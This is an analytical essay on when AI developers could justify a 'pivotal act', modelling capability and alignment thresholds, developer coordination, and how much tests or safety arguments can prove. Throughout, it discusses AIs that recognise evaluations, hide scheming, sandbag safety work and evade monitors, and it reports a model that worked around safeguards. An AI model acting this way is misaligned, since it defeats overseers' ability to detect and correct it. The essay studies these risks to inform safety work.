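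In the model, oversight improves or deteriorates continuously because each generation of AI helps build and monitor the next, and there is no single moment at which people hand over control. If this is right, the upper threshold for a pivotal act depends partly on how well people managed earlier AI systems. Two developers with equally capable AIs could be justified in trusting them to very different degrees, so one might have a window while the other had none.

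## Deciding when neither threshold can be located

The calculations so far have used a known lower threshold and a known curve for how trust in alignment falls. Real developers would have only rough estimates of both, so even if a window existed, they might miss it because they did not know exactly where it began or ended.

### Choosing a level in advance

Suppose developers must choose one capability level, *c*, before they build their AI, and get one attempt at a pivotal act. Suppose also that any AI below the upper threshold is aligned and any AI above it is misaligned, so the only uncertainty is where the thresholds lie. The attempt then succeeds only if *c* is above the lower threshold and below the upper one.

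For illustration, let the developers' best estimates be level 7 for the lower threshold and level 10 for the upper one. Their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of *σ*, which means that about two thirds of the errors are smaller than *σ*. The probability of success is

Φ((*c* − 7) / *σ*) × Φ((10 − *c*) / *σ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than *x* standard deviations above its average. The formula multiplies the chance that the AI is strong enough by the chance that it is still aligned.

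The best choice is level 8.5, halfway between the two estimates. It succeeds 87 percent of the time if *σ* is 1, 60 percent if *σ* is 2, and 48 percent if *σ* is 3. The expected width of the window is three units in every case, so developers can infer little about their chances from the expected width alone.

For people who expect the window to be empty, greater uncertainty instead raises the chance of success. If the best estimate of the upper threshold were 6 instead of 10, the best choice would succeed 10 percent of the time when *σ* is 1 and 19 percent when it is 3, because larger errors make it more likely that a window exists. Both chances are too low to justify acting if the alternative is worth 0.6.

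These figures count an AI that is too weak as just as bad as one that is misaligned, but developers who realize that their AI is too weak can give up the act and adopt the best alternative, whereas a misaligned AI may destroy everything. If the alternative is worth 0.6 and *σ* is 2, the best level drops from 8.5 to about 7.4. The chance of carrying out the act falls from 60 to 52 percent, but the chance of overshooting the upper threshold falls from 23 to 10 percent, and the expected value rises from 0.70 to 0.75.

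Falling short is harmless only if the developers notice before they attempt the act, since a bungled attempt could provoke retaliation.

### Raising capability in steps

Developers may not have to choose a level in advance. They could start with a weak AI, raise its capability in small steps, and check after each one whether the act has become possible. If they stop as soon as it has, they will act at the lower threshold and fail only if the upper threshold is below it. The gap between the thresholds has a mean of three units and a standard deviation of *σ*√2, so the probability of success is Φ(3 / (*σ*√2)).

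| Standard deviation of each estimate | Best level chosen in advance | Small steps | Chance that no window exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 98% | 2% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 48% | 76% | 24% |

*Probability of success, with the chance of an empty window for comparison. Illustrative numbers, not estimates.*

When *σ* is 2, developers who choose a level in advance fail 40 percent of the time. In 14 percent of all cases no level would have worked, and in the other 26 percent a window existed but they missed it. Taking small steps avoids all the failures in that 26 percent.

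The developers also learn where the lower threshold is before they have to act. If the act became possible only at level 9.5, there would be a 60 percent chance that the upper threshold was higher, so acting would be no better than an alternative worth 0.6. If the act became possible only at a higher level than that, they should decline to act. Being willing to decline raises the expected value of the stepwise approach from 0.86 to 0.87.

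This approach assumes that developers can detect the lower threshold without carrying out the act. Suppose instead that the error in their tests has a standard deviation of one unit, and that they cannot try again if the AI is too weak. If they add a fixed safety margin to the measured threshold, the best margin is about 1.5 units. With that margin, they succeed only 63 percent of the time when *σ* is 2, hardly better than if they had chosen a level in advance.

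Carlsmith says that people may similarly find it too hard to tell when they are in his sweet spot. He also worries that power-seeking AIs would deliberately do worse at safety work than at other work. If an AI hid its abilities this way, developers could keep making it more capable after the pivotal act had become possible.

The approach also assumes that no step is itself fatal. If an AI above the upper threshold can do irreparable harm as soon as it runs, developers who pass that threshold while still looking for the lower one will have no chance to decline the act. Smaller steps reduce the overshoot. With steps of one unit, developers pass the lower threshold by half a unit on average, which lowers their chance of success from 86 to about 81 percent when *σ* is 2. Steps of two units lower it to about 76 percent. But very small steps would do more harm than good if each step carried a separate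 1 percent risk of disaster, because thirty small steps would carry a total risk of 26 percent, compared with 3 percent for three large ones.

Errors in the two estimates may also be related. Researchers might misjudge how much capability any difficult task takes, so that both thresholds turned out higher than expected or both turned out lower. The gap between them would then be more predictable. If the correlation between the errors is *ρ*, small steps succeed with probability

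Φ(3 / (*σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*)))).

When *σ* is 2, this is 93 percent for a correlation of +0.5 and 81 percent for a correlation of −0.5. The correlation could be negative if the quality of people's methods for directing AI affected both thresholds. Good methods might let a weaker AI carry out the act and also keep a stronger one trustworthy. Poor methods would do the reverse, which could leave no window at all.

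Correlation has the opposite effect for developers who choose a level in advance. Their chance of success is 56 percent at a correlation of +0.5 and 65 percent at −0.5. A fixed level can be too low or too high. These problems tend to occur in different cases when the thresholds move together and in the same cases when they move in opposite directions, which leaves more cases with neither problem.

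### Unknown thresholds in environmental economics

Economists have studied how to use a natural resource that collapses at an unknown point. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, consider an underground reservoir that salt water will permanently ruin if the stock of fresh water falls too low. If its managers knew the critical level, they should bring the stock to the same level wherever it started. If they do not know it, and the stock starts anywhere within a certain range, they should keep it where it is by taking only as much water as nature replaces. Within this range, they would gain by taking more if they were sure that the critical level was lower, but because they are not sure, the expected loss outweighs the gain.

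To apply this to AI with invented numbers, suppose that a developer's present system is worth 0.80 and a system one unit stronger would be worth 0.85. If the step up carries a 10 percent risk of losing everything, its expected value is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, so the developer should keep the present system. A developer who knew that the step would not reach the fatal threshold should take it.

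Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, finds that people gain nothing by approaching such a threshold gradually if crossing it is equally disastrous however far they go past it. They learn from each step only whether the new level is safe. Suppose a fatal threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between levels 7 and 12. Going from 7 to 9 in one step carries a 40 percent risk. Going to 8 first carries a 20 percent risk, and those who survive face a 25 percent risk on the way to 9, so the total is again 40 percent. In Diekert's model, people should therefore take such a risk all at once or not at all.

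This is consistent with the case for small steps toward a pivotal act. Small steps let developers stop at the lower threshold, whereas Diekert's resource users have no such threshold to look for. They do not make a given increase in capability any safer. Diekert also finds that the more people can already consume safely, the less they should risk to consume more. By the same reasoning, a developer whose weaker AI is already doing valuable safety research has less reason to risk a stronger one.

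A gradual approach is sometimes best even with a single threshold. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, model a policymaker who learns about a climate threshold by observing how the climate responds in each period. The possibility of crossing it raises the optimal carbon tax by a growing amount over time and lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. Diekert identifies two features of their model that can make learning continue over many periods: damage increases with the distance past the threshold, and the economy can change only gradually. If a slightly misaligned AI would do much less damage than a badly misaligned one, developers would also have a reason to keep each step small.

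The comparison with natural resources has other flaws. People benefit from a reservoir at every level, but an AI below the lower threshold cannot carry out the act. Developers who have not reached that threshold give up the act if they stop where they are.

Staying put also keeps the reservoir safe indefinitely, because only its users can trigger the disaster, but developers who stop still face the hazard of waiting, since a rival may continue. Tsur and Zemel (2021), in *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats*, classify environmental catastrophes partly by what triggers them, and the trigger can make a large difference to what people should do. If a catastrophe may come whatever they do, restraint protects them less, and they may do better to take what benefits they can first.

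Unlike a safe water level, which stays safe from year to year, a capability level that was safe for one AI system may be unsafe for the next, because two equally capable systems may have different goals. If developers change their training method between steps, the upper threshold may move too.

### Crossing a threshold without noticing

In the reservoir models, people know at once when they have crossed the threshold, but developers who take a step past the upper threshold for alignment may not find out. A system that is too weak for a task usually fails at it visibly, whereas a misaligned AI may do exactly what an aligned one would do until it has enough power to act differently.

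Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a tipping point that people can cross without noticing. Crossing it does not cause a catastrophe immediately, but one may then arrive at any time. If people initially think there is a probability *q* that they have already crossed, and catastrophes arrive after a crossing at a rate of Δ a year, then after *t* years without a catastrophe the probability is

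*q* e^(−Δ*t*) / (1 − *q* + *q* e^(−Δ*t*)).

Suppose *q* is 90 percent. If Δ is 1, the estimate falls to 77 percent after one quiet year and to 6 percent after five. If Δ is 0.1, the estimate is still 85 percent after five. If a misaligned AI would do no harm until the developers gave it control of the act, Δ would be zero before then, and the estimate would stay at 90 percent however long they waited.

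What people can learn from survival also depends on when they reached their present position. Guillouet and Martimort compare people who advanced early and then stopped with people who have just made the same advance. If the first group had crossed the tipping point, a catastrophe would probably have happened by now, so their survival is reassuring, while the second group has learned almost nothing yet. Similarly, a developer that has run a level 7 system for two years has better evidence than one that reached level 7 last week, as long as a misaligned system would have had some chance of revealing itself in that time.

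Guillouet and Martimort find that people have a reason to become more careful as survival makes them more confident, because they have more to lose if the tipping point is still ahead. In one of their examples, people have no reason to keep their activity level below 2 once they have crossed the tipping point. Those who know it is ahead start at about 0.6, while those who think there is a 90 percent chance they have already crossed it start at about 1.85. After roughly five units of time without a catastrophe, the second group becomes more cautious than the first.

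Even if the best systems are already past the upper threshold, developers who suspect that their AI is misaligned can still refuse to give it control of a pivotal act, shut it down, or at least avoid making it stronger, provided it does not already have the power to stop them. In Guillouet and Martimort's model, by contrast, nothing people do after crossing affects the chance of a catastrophe. That assumption does not fit AI well, but developers might rely on it to conclude that they may as well keep going.

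If developers had a warning signal that was often wrong, their best policy might change repeatedly. Tankov (2025) models climate policy when the tipping point is uncertain and crossing it can be detected only imperfectly. He finds that the best policy alternates between strong and weak restrictions as the perceived risk changes. While preparing for a pivotal act, developers could likewise tighten restrictions on an AI after a worrying test and relax them after several good ones.

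### Several developers with separate estimates

When several developers could carry out a pivotal act, the one that most overestimates its safety is the most likely to go ahead. Suppose the evidence supports 70 percent confidence in alignment, and acting requires 84 percent, as in the earlier example with a perfect test and a 10 percent hazard of waiting. Each developer's estimate of the confidence the evidence supports has an error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single developer will wrongly conclude that it should act 8 percent of the time. If five developers judge independently, at least one will make this mistake 34 percent of the time.

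Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if everybody involved cares only about the common good and nobody is biased toward acting. The winner's curse at auctions works the same way. The highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value, and so to pay too much. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less than their own estimates.

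Developers can make a similar correction by assuming that the others have looked at comparable evidence and decided against acting. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues assume that an initiative is as likely to be harmful as beneficial and that estimates of its value are about as variable as the value itself. If only one person can undertake it, they should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can, each should require an estimate at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and if four can, at least 1.

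With five developers and the numbers above, each would need a bar of about 91 percent to bring the chance of a wrongful act back down to 8 percent. The higher bar would not necessarily make the group too timid. If the evidence supported 90 percent confidence, a single developer with a bar of 84 percent would act 73 percent of the time, while at least one of five developers with a bar of 91 percent would act 95 percent of the time. A majority vote would prevent more wrongful acts but also some justified ones.

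| Who decides | Act goes ahead when evidence supports 70% | Act goes ahead when evidence supports 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One developer with an 84% bar | 8% | 73% |
| Any of five with an 84% bar | 34% | More than 99% |
| Any of five with a 91% bar | 8% | 95% |
| A majority of five with an 84% bar | 0.5% | 87% |

*Errors are independent and the act requires 84 percent confidence. Illustrative numbers, not estimates.*

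Real developers would probably make correlated errors, since they read the same research and use similar tests. If they all made exactly the same error, five developers would be no more likely to act wrongly than one, and the 91 percent bar would prevent many justified acts. A vote would not help either, because all five would vote the same way.

The developers may also be judging different AIs. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, but one developer may be the most confident because its AI really is the safest, so the bar should rise by less. How much less depends on how much of the variation in their estimates reflects real differences in safety, which would be hard to determine while the developers kept their methods secret.

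Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example of a decision that depended on a judgment about a rival. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium might produce a chain reaction and an enormously powerful explosion. He first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. A developer that overestimates the threat from its rivals would make a similar mistake, because it would underestimate how well the world could do without a pivotal act.

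People who could each act alone could agree to decide together. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference produced guidelines the following year. Developers planning a pivotal act could not consult their rivals so openly. For people who cannot communicate, Bostrom and colleagues suggest acting only if they think a majority of those able to act would approve. Their prediction may be wrong, but unusually optimistic people would at least have to consider why others disagree.

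The choice of voters also matters. If only those able to act could vote, a group that gave up developing powerful AI because it thought the technology too dangerous would be excluded, and the remaining voters would tend to be more optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the possibility of giving a vote to everyone the initiative would affect, and ask whether someone who plans to ignore an unfavorable result should have a vote.

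The unilateralist's curse can also block good plans. When a plan needs everyone's cooperation, whoever most underestimates its value can stop it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. A worldwide ban on advanced AI might likewise fail if one government wrongly thought it harmful. Errors of judgment could therefore make a pivotal act too likely while also reducing the chance of a ban, its best alternative.

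Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may seem to count against their argument, because dissidents acting alone have often done much good. Most people who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents on the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg gave to the press, presumably thought that nobody should. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that society should not discourage such dissidents. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The historical record is also a poor guide to acts that could end humanity, because people survived the mistakes of past dissidents, including the release of rabbits in Australia in 1859, which ruined large areas of farmland.

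### Choosing without defensible probabilities

The calculations above assume that developers can quantify their uncertainty. But they may have no good reason to prefer a standard deviation of 1 to one of 3, or to center the upper threshold at 10 instead of 6. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity.

One response is to assign probabilities anyway and choose the option with the highest expected value. Developers who know nothing about a threshold might treat every capability level as equally likely, but the result depends on the scale they use, and they have no reason to prefer one scale over another. Suppose they measure capability by how long a task takes people, and think the threshold lies somewhere between 1 hour and 10,000 hours. If they treat every hour as equally likely, they will put the midpoint at about 5,000 hours. If they treat every doubling as equally likely,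 they will put it at 100 hours.

An expected-value calculation at least treats acting and not acting the same way, because it allows inaction to have a low value. But the value of inaction may be as uncertain as the probability of alignment, and a developer that wants to act can easily choose figures that support its decision.

Another response is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If not acting guarantees a value of 0.6 and acting might destroy everything, developers should act only if they are certain of alignment. But if a rival might destroy everything when they don't act, both options have the same worst outcome and the rule gives no answer. This holds even if the AI is 99 percent likely to be aligned and the world is almost certain to end without the act, because the rule ignores how likely each outcome is. The rule therefore opposes acting only if the worst outcome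 of inaction is assumed to be better than the worst outcome of acting.

A less extreme version of this rule uses ranges of probabilities. Suppose developers can estimate only that their AI has between a 50 and a 90 percent chance of being aligned, and that the world has between a 30 and an 80 percent chance of a good future without the act. If they use the most pessimistic figure for each option, acting is worth 0.5 and not acting is worth 0.3, so they should act. If they use the most pessimistic figure for acting but the middle of the range for not acting, not acting is worth 0.55, so they should not act. Anyone who calls the second approach cautious has to explain why they assess inaction more generously than action.

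*Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) shows that aversion to this kind of uncertainty affects the best policy in two ways. One concerns how a policy changes the probability of crossing a tipping point, and the other how differently the policy works before and after the crossing. Aversion to uncertainty is therefore not simply a reason to do less. Developers who dislike uncertainty and are considering a pivotal act have to consider how uncertain their prospects would be if they held back, as well as if they went ahead.

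Developers could instead refrain from acting by default, and act only if they can justify a high enough probability of success. This rule assumes either that inaction is tolerable or that people are less responsible for disasters they fail to prevent than for disasters they cause. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery challenges the first assumption, but the default can be reasonable even if inaction is dangerous, because it protects people who have not agreed to the gamble. It also limits the unilateralist's curse by preventing the most optimistic developer from acting on a guess.

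Those who favor such a default also need to specify what counts as inaction. A developer that postpones a pivotal act but keeps making its AI stronger may cross the upper threshold without ever deciding to act. If the default also covered capability, the developer would have to stop making its AI stronger, even if its rivals continued. That could be disastrous if there is strong evidence that a rival is about to launch a dangerous AI. The default is easier to defend if the threat from rivals is as hard to estimate as the AI's alignment, because without it a developer could justify almost any act by imagining that a rival was about to do something worse.

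## Evidence for alignment before an act that cannot be rehearsed

Operators who need 84 or 95 percent confidence in alignment still have to find out whether they have it. They cannot rehearse a pivotal act, because an AI powerful enough for a realistic rehearsal would also be powerful enough to ruin everything. Soares sorts alignment proposals by what developers would rely on at launch: a check of the AI's plan, an understanding of its thinking, or its record on similar tasks. He expects all of them to fail, although he is surer about some than others.

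### Soares's three justifications

If developers could check an AI's plans thoroughly enough, the AI's motives would not matter. They could build an AI that only writes plans, and carry out a plan only after reviewing it and being sure it would work. Soares objects that people cannot judge a plan powerful enough to end the danger. Such a plan might be a very long string of instructions for building molecular machines. Reviewers might work out what the string was supposed to do, but they could hardly confirm that it did that and nothing else.

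A real plan also leaves many decisions for later, because the AI's next step depends on how its experiments turn out. Soares compares such a plan to a tree rather than a story. Reviewers who approve it are trusting the AI to choose well among branches they have never seen, so they still need to know how it thinks.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, whatever the motives of the AI that wrote it, but Yudkowsky knows of no pivotal act that needs only proofs. For work in the physical world, people could divide the plan into small steps and approve each one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this protects people less than it seems to. One of the company's models, built to work alone for long periods, took steps that could each look acceptable but together led to something its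 operators would not have approved. OpenAI responded by monitoring whole sequences of actions, which requires a reviewer who can tell what a sequence will lead to.

Developers who understood the AI's thinking could see how it arrived at the plan and be confident that it never considered killing anyone. Soares objects that developers train today's AIs rather than design them part by part, and understand very little of what goes on inside them. He also expects an AI with almost any ambitious goal to have reasons to gain power and resist correction, and he thinks developers are doing far too little to counter this. He calls this objection his weakest. It concerns what people understand now, and they may come to understand more.

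Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, was more hopeful in *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay. He reported that several independent methods, including some that examine a model's internal workings, had revealed important facts about a model's alignment that ordinary tests of behavior did not. He also knew of essentially no case in which ordinary training had produced a misalignment that thorough testing of this kind clearly could not have caught. But he would not know of a misalignment that had escaped every method. One participant in an online discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book said he would be more optimistic if people could fully interpret GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019.

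People come to trust most machines through their record on similar tasks. Soares knows of no realistic pivotal act with safe equivalents on which an AI could build such a record. He adds that an AI able to design molecular machines could probably tell practice from the real thing, and would have a reason to behave well during practice whatever it wanted. Developers might avoid the problem by choosing a different kind of act. If AIs ended the danger mainly by doing an enormous amount of ordinary safety research, as Carlsmith hopes they might, each month's work would resemble the last, so their record would be directly relevant.

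Some proposals combine a track record with an understanding of the AI's thinking. Soares describes an early plan by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to build an AI's reasoning out of short, humanlike thoughts. People know what short human thoughts are like and could test the parts many times, so they might trust the whole. Soares doubts that the first powerful AIs will be built this way. He also asks how anyone would know that a chain of harmless thoughts long enough to invent molecular machines for a good purpose could not also invent them for a terrible one.

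Soares's pessimism about track records depends heavily on his belief that an early AGI will be able to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Many of his colleagues expect a slower and smoother transition. Soares says that he has trouble picturing such a transition, and so is not a good person to ask what could justify a launch in that case.

### The first critical try, premise by premise

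Yudkowsky has a more general argument that no record from safe conditions can be enough. It has five main premises:

1. People cannot learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Whatever they learn from failures must come from AIs too weak to do this.
2. Developers train an AI by observing what it does and correcting it. They cannot correct behavior that has already killed them, so they must do the training while the AI is harmless, and its alignment must then carry over to conditions in which it is not.
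3. They cannot close this gap by practicing the act itself. No known pivotal act is easy enough for an AI to learn from millions of cheap, safe attempts.
4. Greater intelligence is itself a large change in conditions. A more intelligent AI has more options and may think in new ways, so problems that developers fixed earlier may return.
5. Many problems will not appear at all while AIs are still safe. An AI may, for example, begin to behave well on purpose in order to deceive its developers.

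Yudkowsky concludes that developers will have to rely on alignment methods that nobody has tested in the conditions that matter. For illustration, he supposes that about half the problems of superintelligence first appear after AIs have begun to deceive people deliberately. Researchers could try to produce these problems earlier in a laboratory, but he thinks this would help only as far as they could predict the problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still worked on the real ones.

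Nobody disputes that people cannot learn from a mistake that kills them. The argument is weaker on how much the change in conditions matters. As one critic pointed out, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Conditions always differ somewhat between a test and real use, and the premises do not show that this difference is one that causes failure. The "half" is also Yudkowsky's guess in the absence of better information, so it cannot support an estimate of the risk.

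Critics can draw an objection from the third premise. If an AI can carry out an act it has never practiced, its abilities must survive the change in conditions, so critics can ask why good aims would not survive it too. Yudkowsky answers that the world corrects an AI's false beliefs, because plans based on them fail, but does not correct its aims in the same way. An AI with accurate beliefs can achieve its aims even if they are bad.

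In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument by contrasting the period Before an AI has a realistic option of killing everyone with the period After it does. In both periods, the AI knows whether it has that option. They ask readers to imagine testing a co-worker named Bob as a possible dictator by making him the mock dictator of a small town. Bob may behave perfectly, but the townspeople are watching him and can still throw him out. He would face a very different temptation if he could order the army to intimidate parliament.

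More realistic tests might not solve the problem. Researchers could try to convince an AI that it had a real chance to take over, and then study its reaction. But they would need a theory of how its mind works to know whether it believed them, and a theory of how minds change as they grow more capable to apply the result to a superintelligence. Nobody could fully test either theory without giving an AI a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers have sometimes got space probes right on the first attempt, but only when they had a solid understanding of what they were building.

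### Whether failures would show at a smaller scale first

An alignment researcher who took part in the online discussion thought the story of Bob left out most of his career. AIs begin with short, well-defined tasks, and will go on to do the work of an intern, a junior employee, and a manager, and perhaps run a town and then a province before anyone offers them a country. To surprise everybody at the end, they would have to hide their intentions perfectly at every stage, while still being imperfect at everything else. He thought it much more likely that failures of growing size would give people many chances to notice, rather than just one, though people might ignore them all.

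OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports him, because people noticed a model's failures, survived them, and learned from them. During limited internal use of its long-running model, OpenAI saw unwanted behavior that its earlier tests had missed. Previous models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often tried to get around it. The company paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, improved the model's training, and added monitoring. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

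But the model was not hiding, and in one case it explained both to the user and in its reasoning that it was getting around a safeguard. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the same discussion, agreed that researchers will probably be able to study AIs that conceal their aims, but he described how this could go wrong. Suppose that, on the invented scale used earlier, AIs above level 5 can hide their intentions reliably and AIs at level 7 can take over. Researchers could then study only the schemers below level 5, and whatever they learned would still have to hold at level 7. The schemers they catch may also differ from the ones they miss in ways other than how well they hide.

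Near level 5, if an AI stopped scheming after researchers changed its training, they also could not be sure whether they had removed the scheming or made the AI slightly better at concealing it. Greenblatt's example assumes that the AIs cooperate, so a weaker one will wait for a stronger one to take over. If the AIs have different goals, the weaker ones have more reason to take risks early, and people get more warnings.

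Another participant expected companies to see the failures and fix them badly. In his account, a developer puts too little effort into a problem until it interferes with the product. By then it has no time to wait for a real solution, so it uses a technique that makes the misbehavior less frequent. The AI becomes usable again, the remaining misalignment is harder to detect, and the developer moves on to a more capable system.

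The researcher who had extended Bob's career accepted that scheming is among the hardest things to study, but he thought people could still learn useful things about it from present models, even if they learned that the problem gets worse with scale and has no good solution. For a pivotal act, much depends on how far apart the capability levels are at which AIs can hide scheming and at which they can take over. If the two levels are close, the failures people see will come from AIs much like the one that has to carry out the act.

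### How much a clean record can prove

Even if trials resemble the act perfectly, it takes many of them to establish high reliability. If an AI behaves properly in each independent trial with probability *r*, it passes all *n* trials with probability *r*^*n*. Once it has passed them all, testers can claim 95 percent statistical confidence that its reliability is at least *r* if *r*^*n* is no more than 0.05. This means that a less reliable system would have passed every trial at most 5 percent of the time.

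| Reliability to establish | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 60% | 6 |
| 84% | 18 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

*Trials needed for 95 percent statistical confidence.*

A single failure raises the number of trials needed from 59 to 93 for 95 percent reliability, and from 299 to 473 for 99 percent. If the developers retrain the AI after a failure, they have a new system and, strictly speaking, should start counting again.

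Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined a similar problem in aviation, where a critical system may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Testing one copy for that long would take more than 100,000 years. They also calculated what people can infer from failure-free operation if they know almost nothing else about a system. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours without one is

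*t* / (*t* + *s*).

A system that has worked for a year therefore has only an even chance of working for another year. If an AI had behaved well for two years and its operators wanted it to enforce a ten-year ban on other AIs, this rule would give them 17 percent confidence that it would do so without failing. They could justify a higher figure with other evidence, such as knowledge of how the AI works, but most of their confidence would then come from that evidence rather than the testing.

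These calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the system, and an AI that recognizes tests breaks this assumption. Suppose that developers begin with 70 percent confidence that an AI is aligned. If it is misaligned, there is a 20 percent chance that it recognizes every trial and behaves well throughout; otherwise, it has a 10 percent chance of misbehaving in each trial. After 59 clean trials, the developers' confidence should be 92.0 percent. After 299, it should be 92.1 percent, and further trials cannot raise it above that. To reach 99 percent, they would need to know that a misaligned AI has at most about a 2.4 percent chance of recognizing every trial.

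*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given a random example of each kind, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. AI models have become much more capable since then. A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it, but developers who see only good behavior cannot easily tell whether the model is behaving well because it recognized the test.

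### When the argument for safety is wrong

Developers could try to make up for weak tests with a strong theoretical argument, but they would have to allow for the chance that the argument is mistaken. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) discusses this problem for claims that a disaster is extremely unlikely, including the claim that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could not destroy the world. If an argument puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, most of the remaining risk may come from the possibility of a flaw.

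They break the probability of safety into two parts:

P(safe) = P(sound) × P(safe if sound) + P(unsound) × P(safe if unsound).

Suppose an argument for alignment claims 99.9 percent safety, but has a 10 percent chance of being unsound. If it is unsound, the developers have no better estimate than 50 percent. Their overall confidence should then be

0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.949,

or about 95 percent. Strengthening the claim from 99.9 to 100 percent would raise this by less than a tenth of a point. To reach 99 percent overall, the developers would have to reduce the chance that the argument was unsound to about 1.8 percent.

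The result also depends on how likely people would think it was that an AI was aligned without the argument. Someone who would say 90 percent ends up 99 percent confident, while someone who would say 1 percent ends up 90 percent confident. Optimists and pessimists could therefore accept the same argument, agree about the chance of a flaw, and still disagree about whether it met a 95 percent standard.

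A second argument helps if it does not share the first one's flaws. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 percent, and overall confidence rises to 99.4 percent. If they share some assumptions, so that the chance that both are unsound is 5 percent, overall confidence rises only to 97.4 percent.

Ord and colleagues give a real example of experts making a flawed calculation. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. They understood most of the physics very well, but they had not allowed for the contribution of one form of lithium in the fuel, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died.

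An argument for safety can also fail because it leaves something out. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* objects to plans that list worrying scenarios and then monitor an AI for early signs of each, because the list will be incomplete and the monitoring tools are limited. MIRI also expects that very alien or capable systems could produce outcomes that nobody was in a position to expect. The incompleteness of such lists is a good reason to put the chance of an unsound argument well above zero. It does not show how far above, and a developer would need that figure to decide whether to go ahead with the act.

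### Relying on repeated correction

Bowman's essay starts from the view that developers probably won't have a highly confident argument for safety when they need one. He compares his strategy to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers train an AI as well as they can and inspect it with many methods at once. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, and try again. Once the AI seems well aligned, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it.

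In *Putting up Bumpers*, Bowman acknowledges that relying on several imperfect checks largely gives up highly confident, principled arguments for safety. He thinks roughly half a dozen fairly independent checks should catch any dangerous misalignment in AIs at around the level of human experts, even though no single one would be reliable enough. To test the checks, one group of researchers would build a misaligned AI designed to get past all of them. If they succeeded, the checks would be shown to be inadequate, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because there are so many other ways for an AI to be misaligned.

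Bowman warns that repeating the process may also select for AIs that are good at evading checks, since each time developers retrain an AI because it failed a check, they favor whatever passes. He thinks they might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without much harm if their methods are excellent and varied, but a handful of repetitions could be too many if they have only two or three methods and bad luck.

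The trust developers should place in an AI that passes the checks also depends on how often their training produces an aligned one. Suppose that aligned AIs always pass and misaligned ones pass 5 percent of the time. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned AI, one that passes is 95 percent likely to be aligned. If only one attempt in twenty does, it is 51 percent likely to be aligned. Developers would need about two attempts on average to get a pass in the first case and about ten in the second. A long series of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the AI that eventually passes, even before allowing for any tendency of repeated attempts to select for misaligned AIs that pass the checks.

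Bowman argues that, for any standard of confidence developers could plausibly meet soon, building more checks is an easier way to meet it than developing a deeper theory of alignment. He does not claim that this strategy would satisfy every standard, and he limits his argument to early AGI. Once AIs reason substantially better than people, he expects existing training methods to work less well, and the AIs might find ways around the checks that no human tester would have thought of. If Yudkowsky is right that a pivotal act requires more than human ability, the strategy becomes unreliable at about the time the act becomes possible. Bowman hopes that developers will by then have trustworthy human-level AIs to help them align stronger ones.

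### Assurance in late 2026

Anthropic rates the risk that misalignment in its models will cause a catastrophe. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, raised the rating from "very low" to "low". The company said that recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low".

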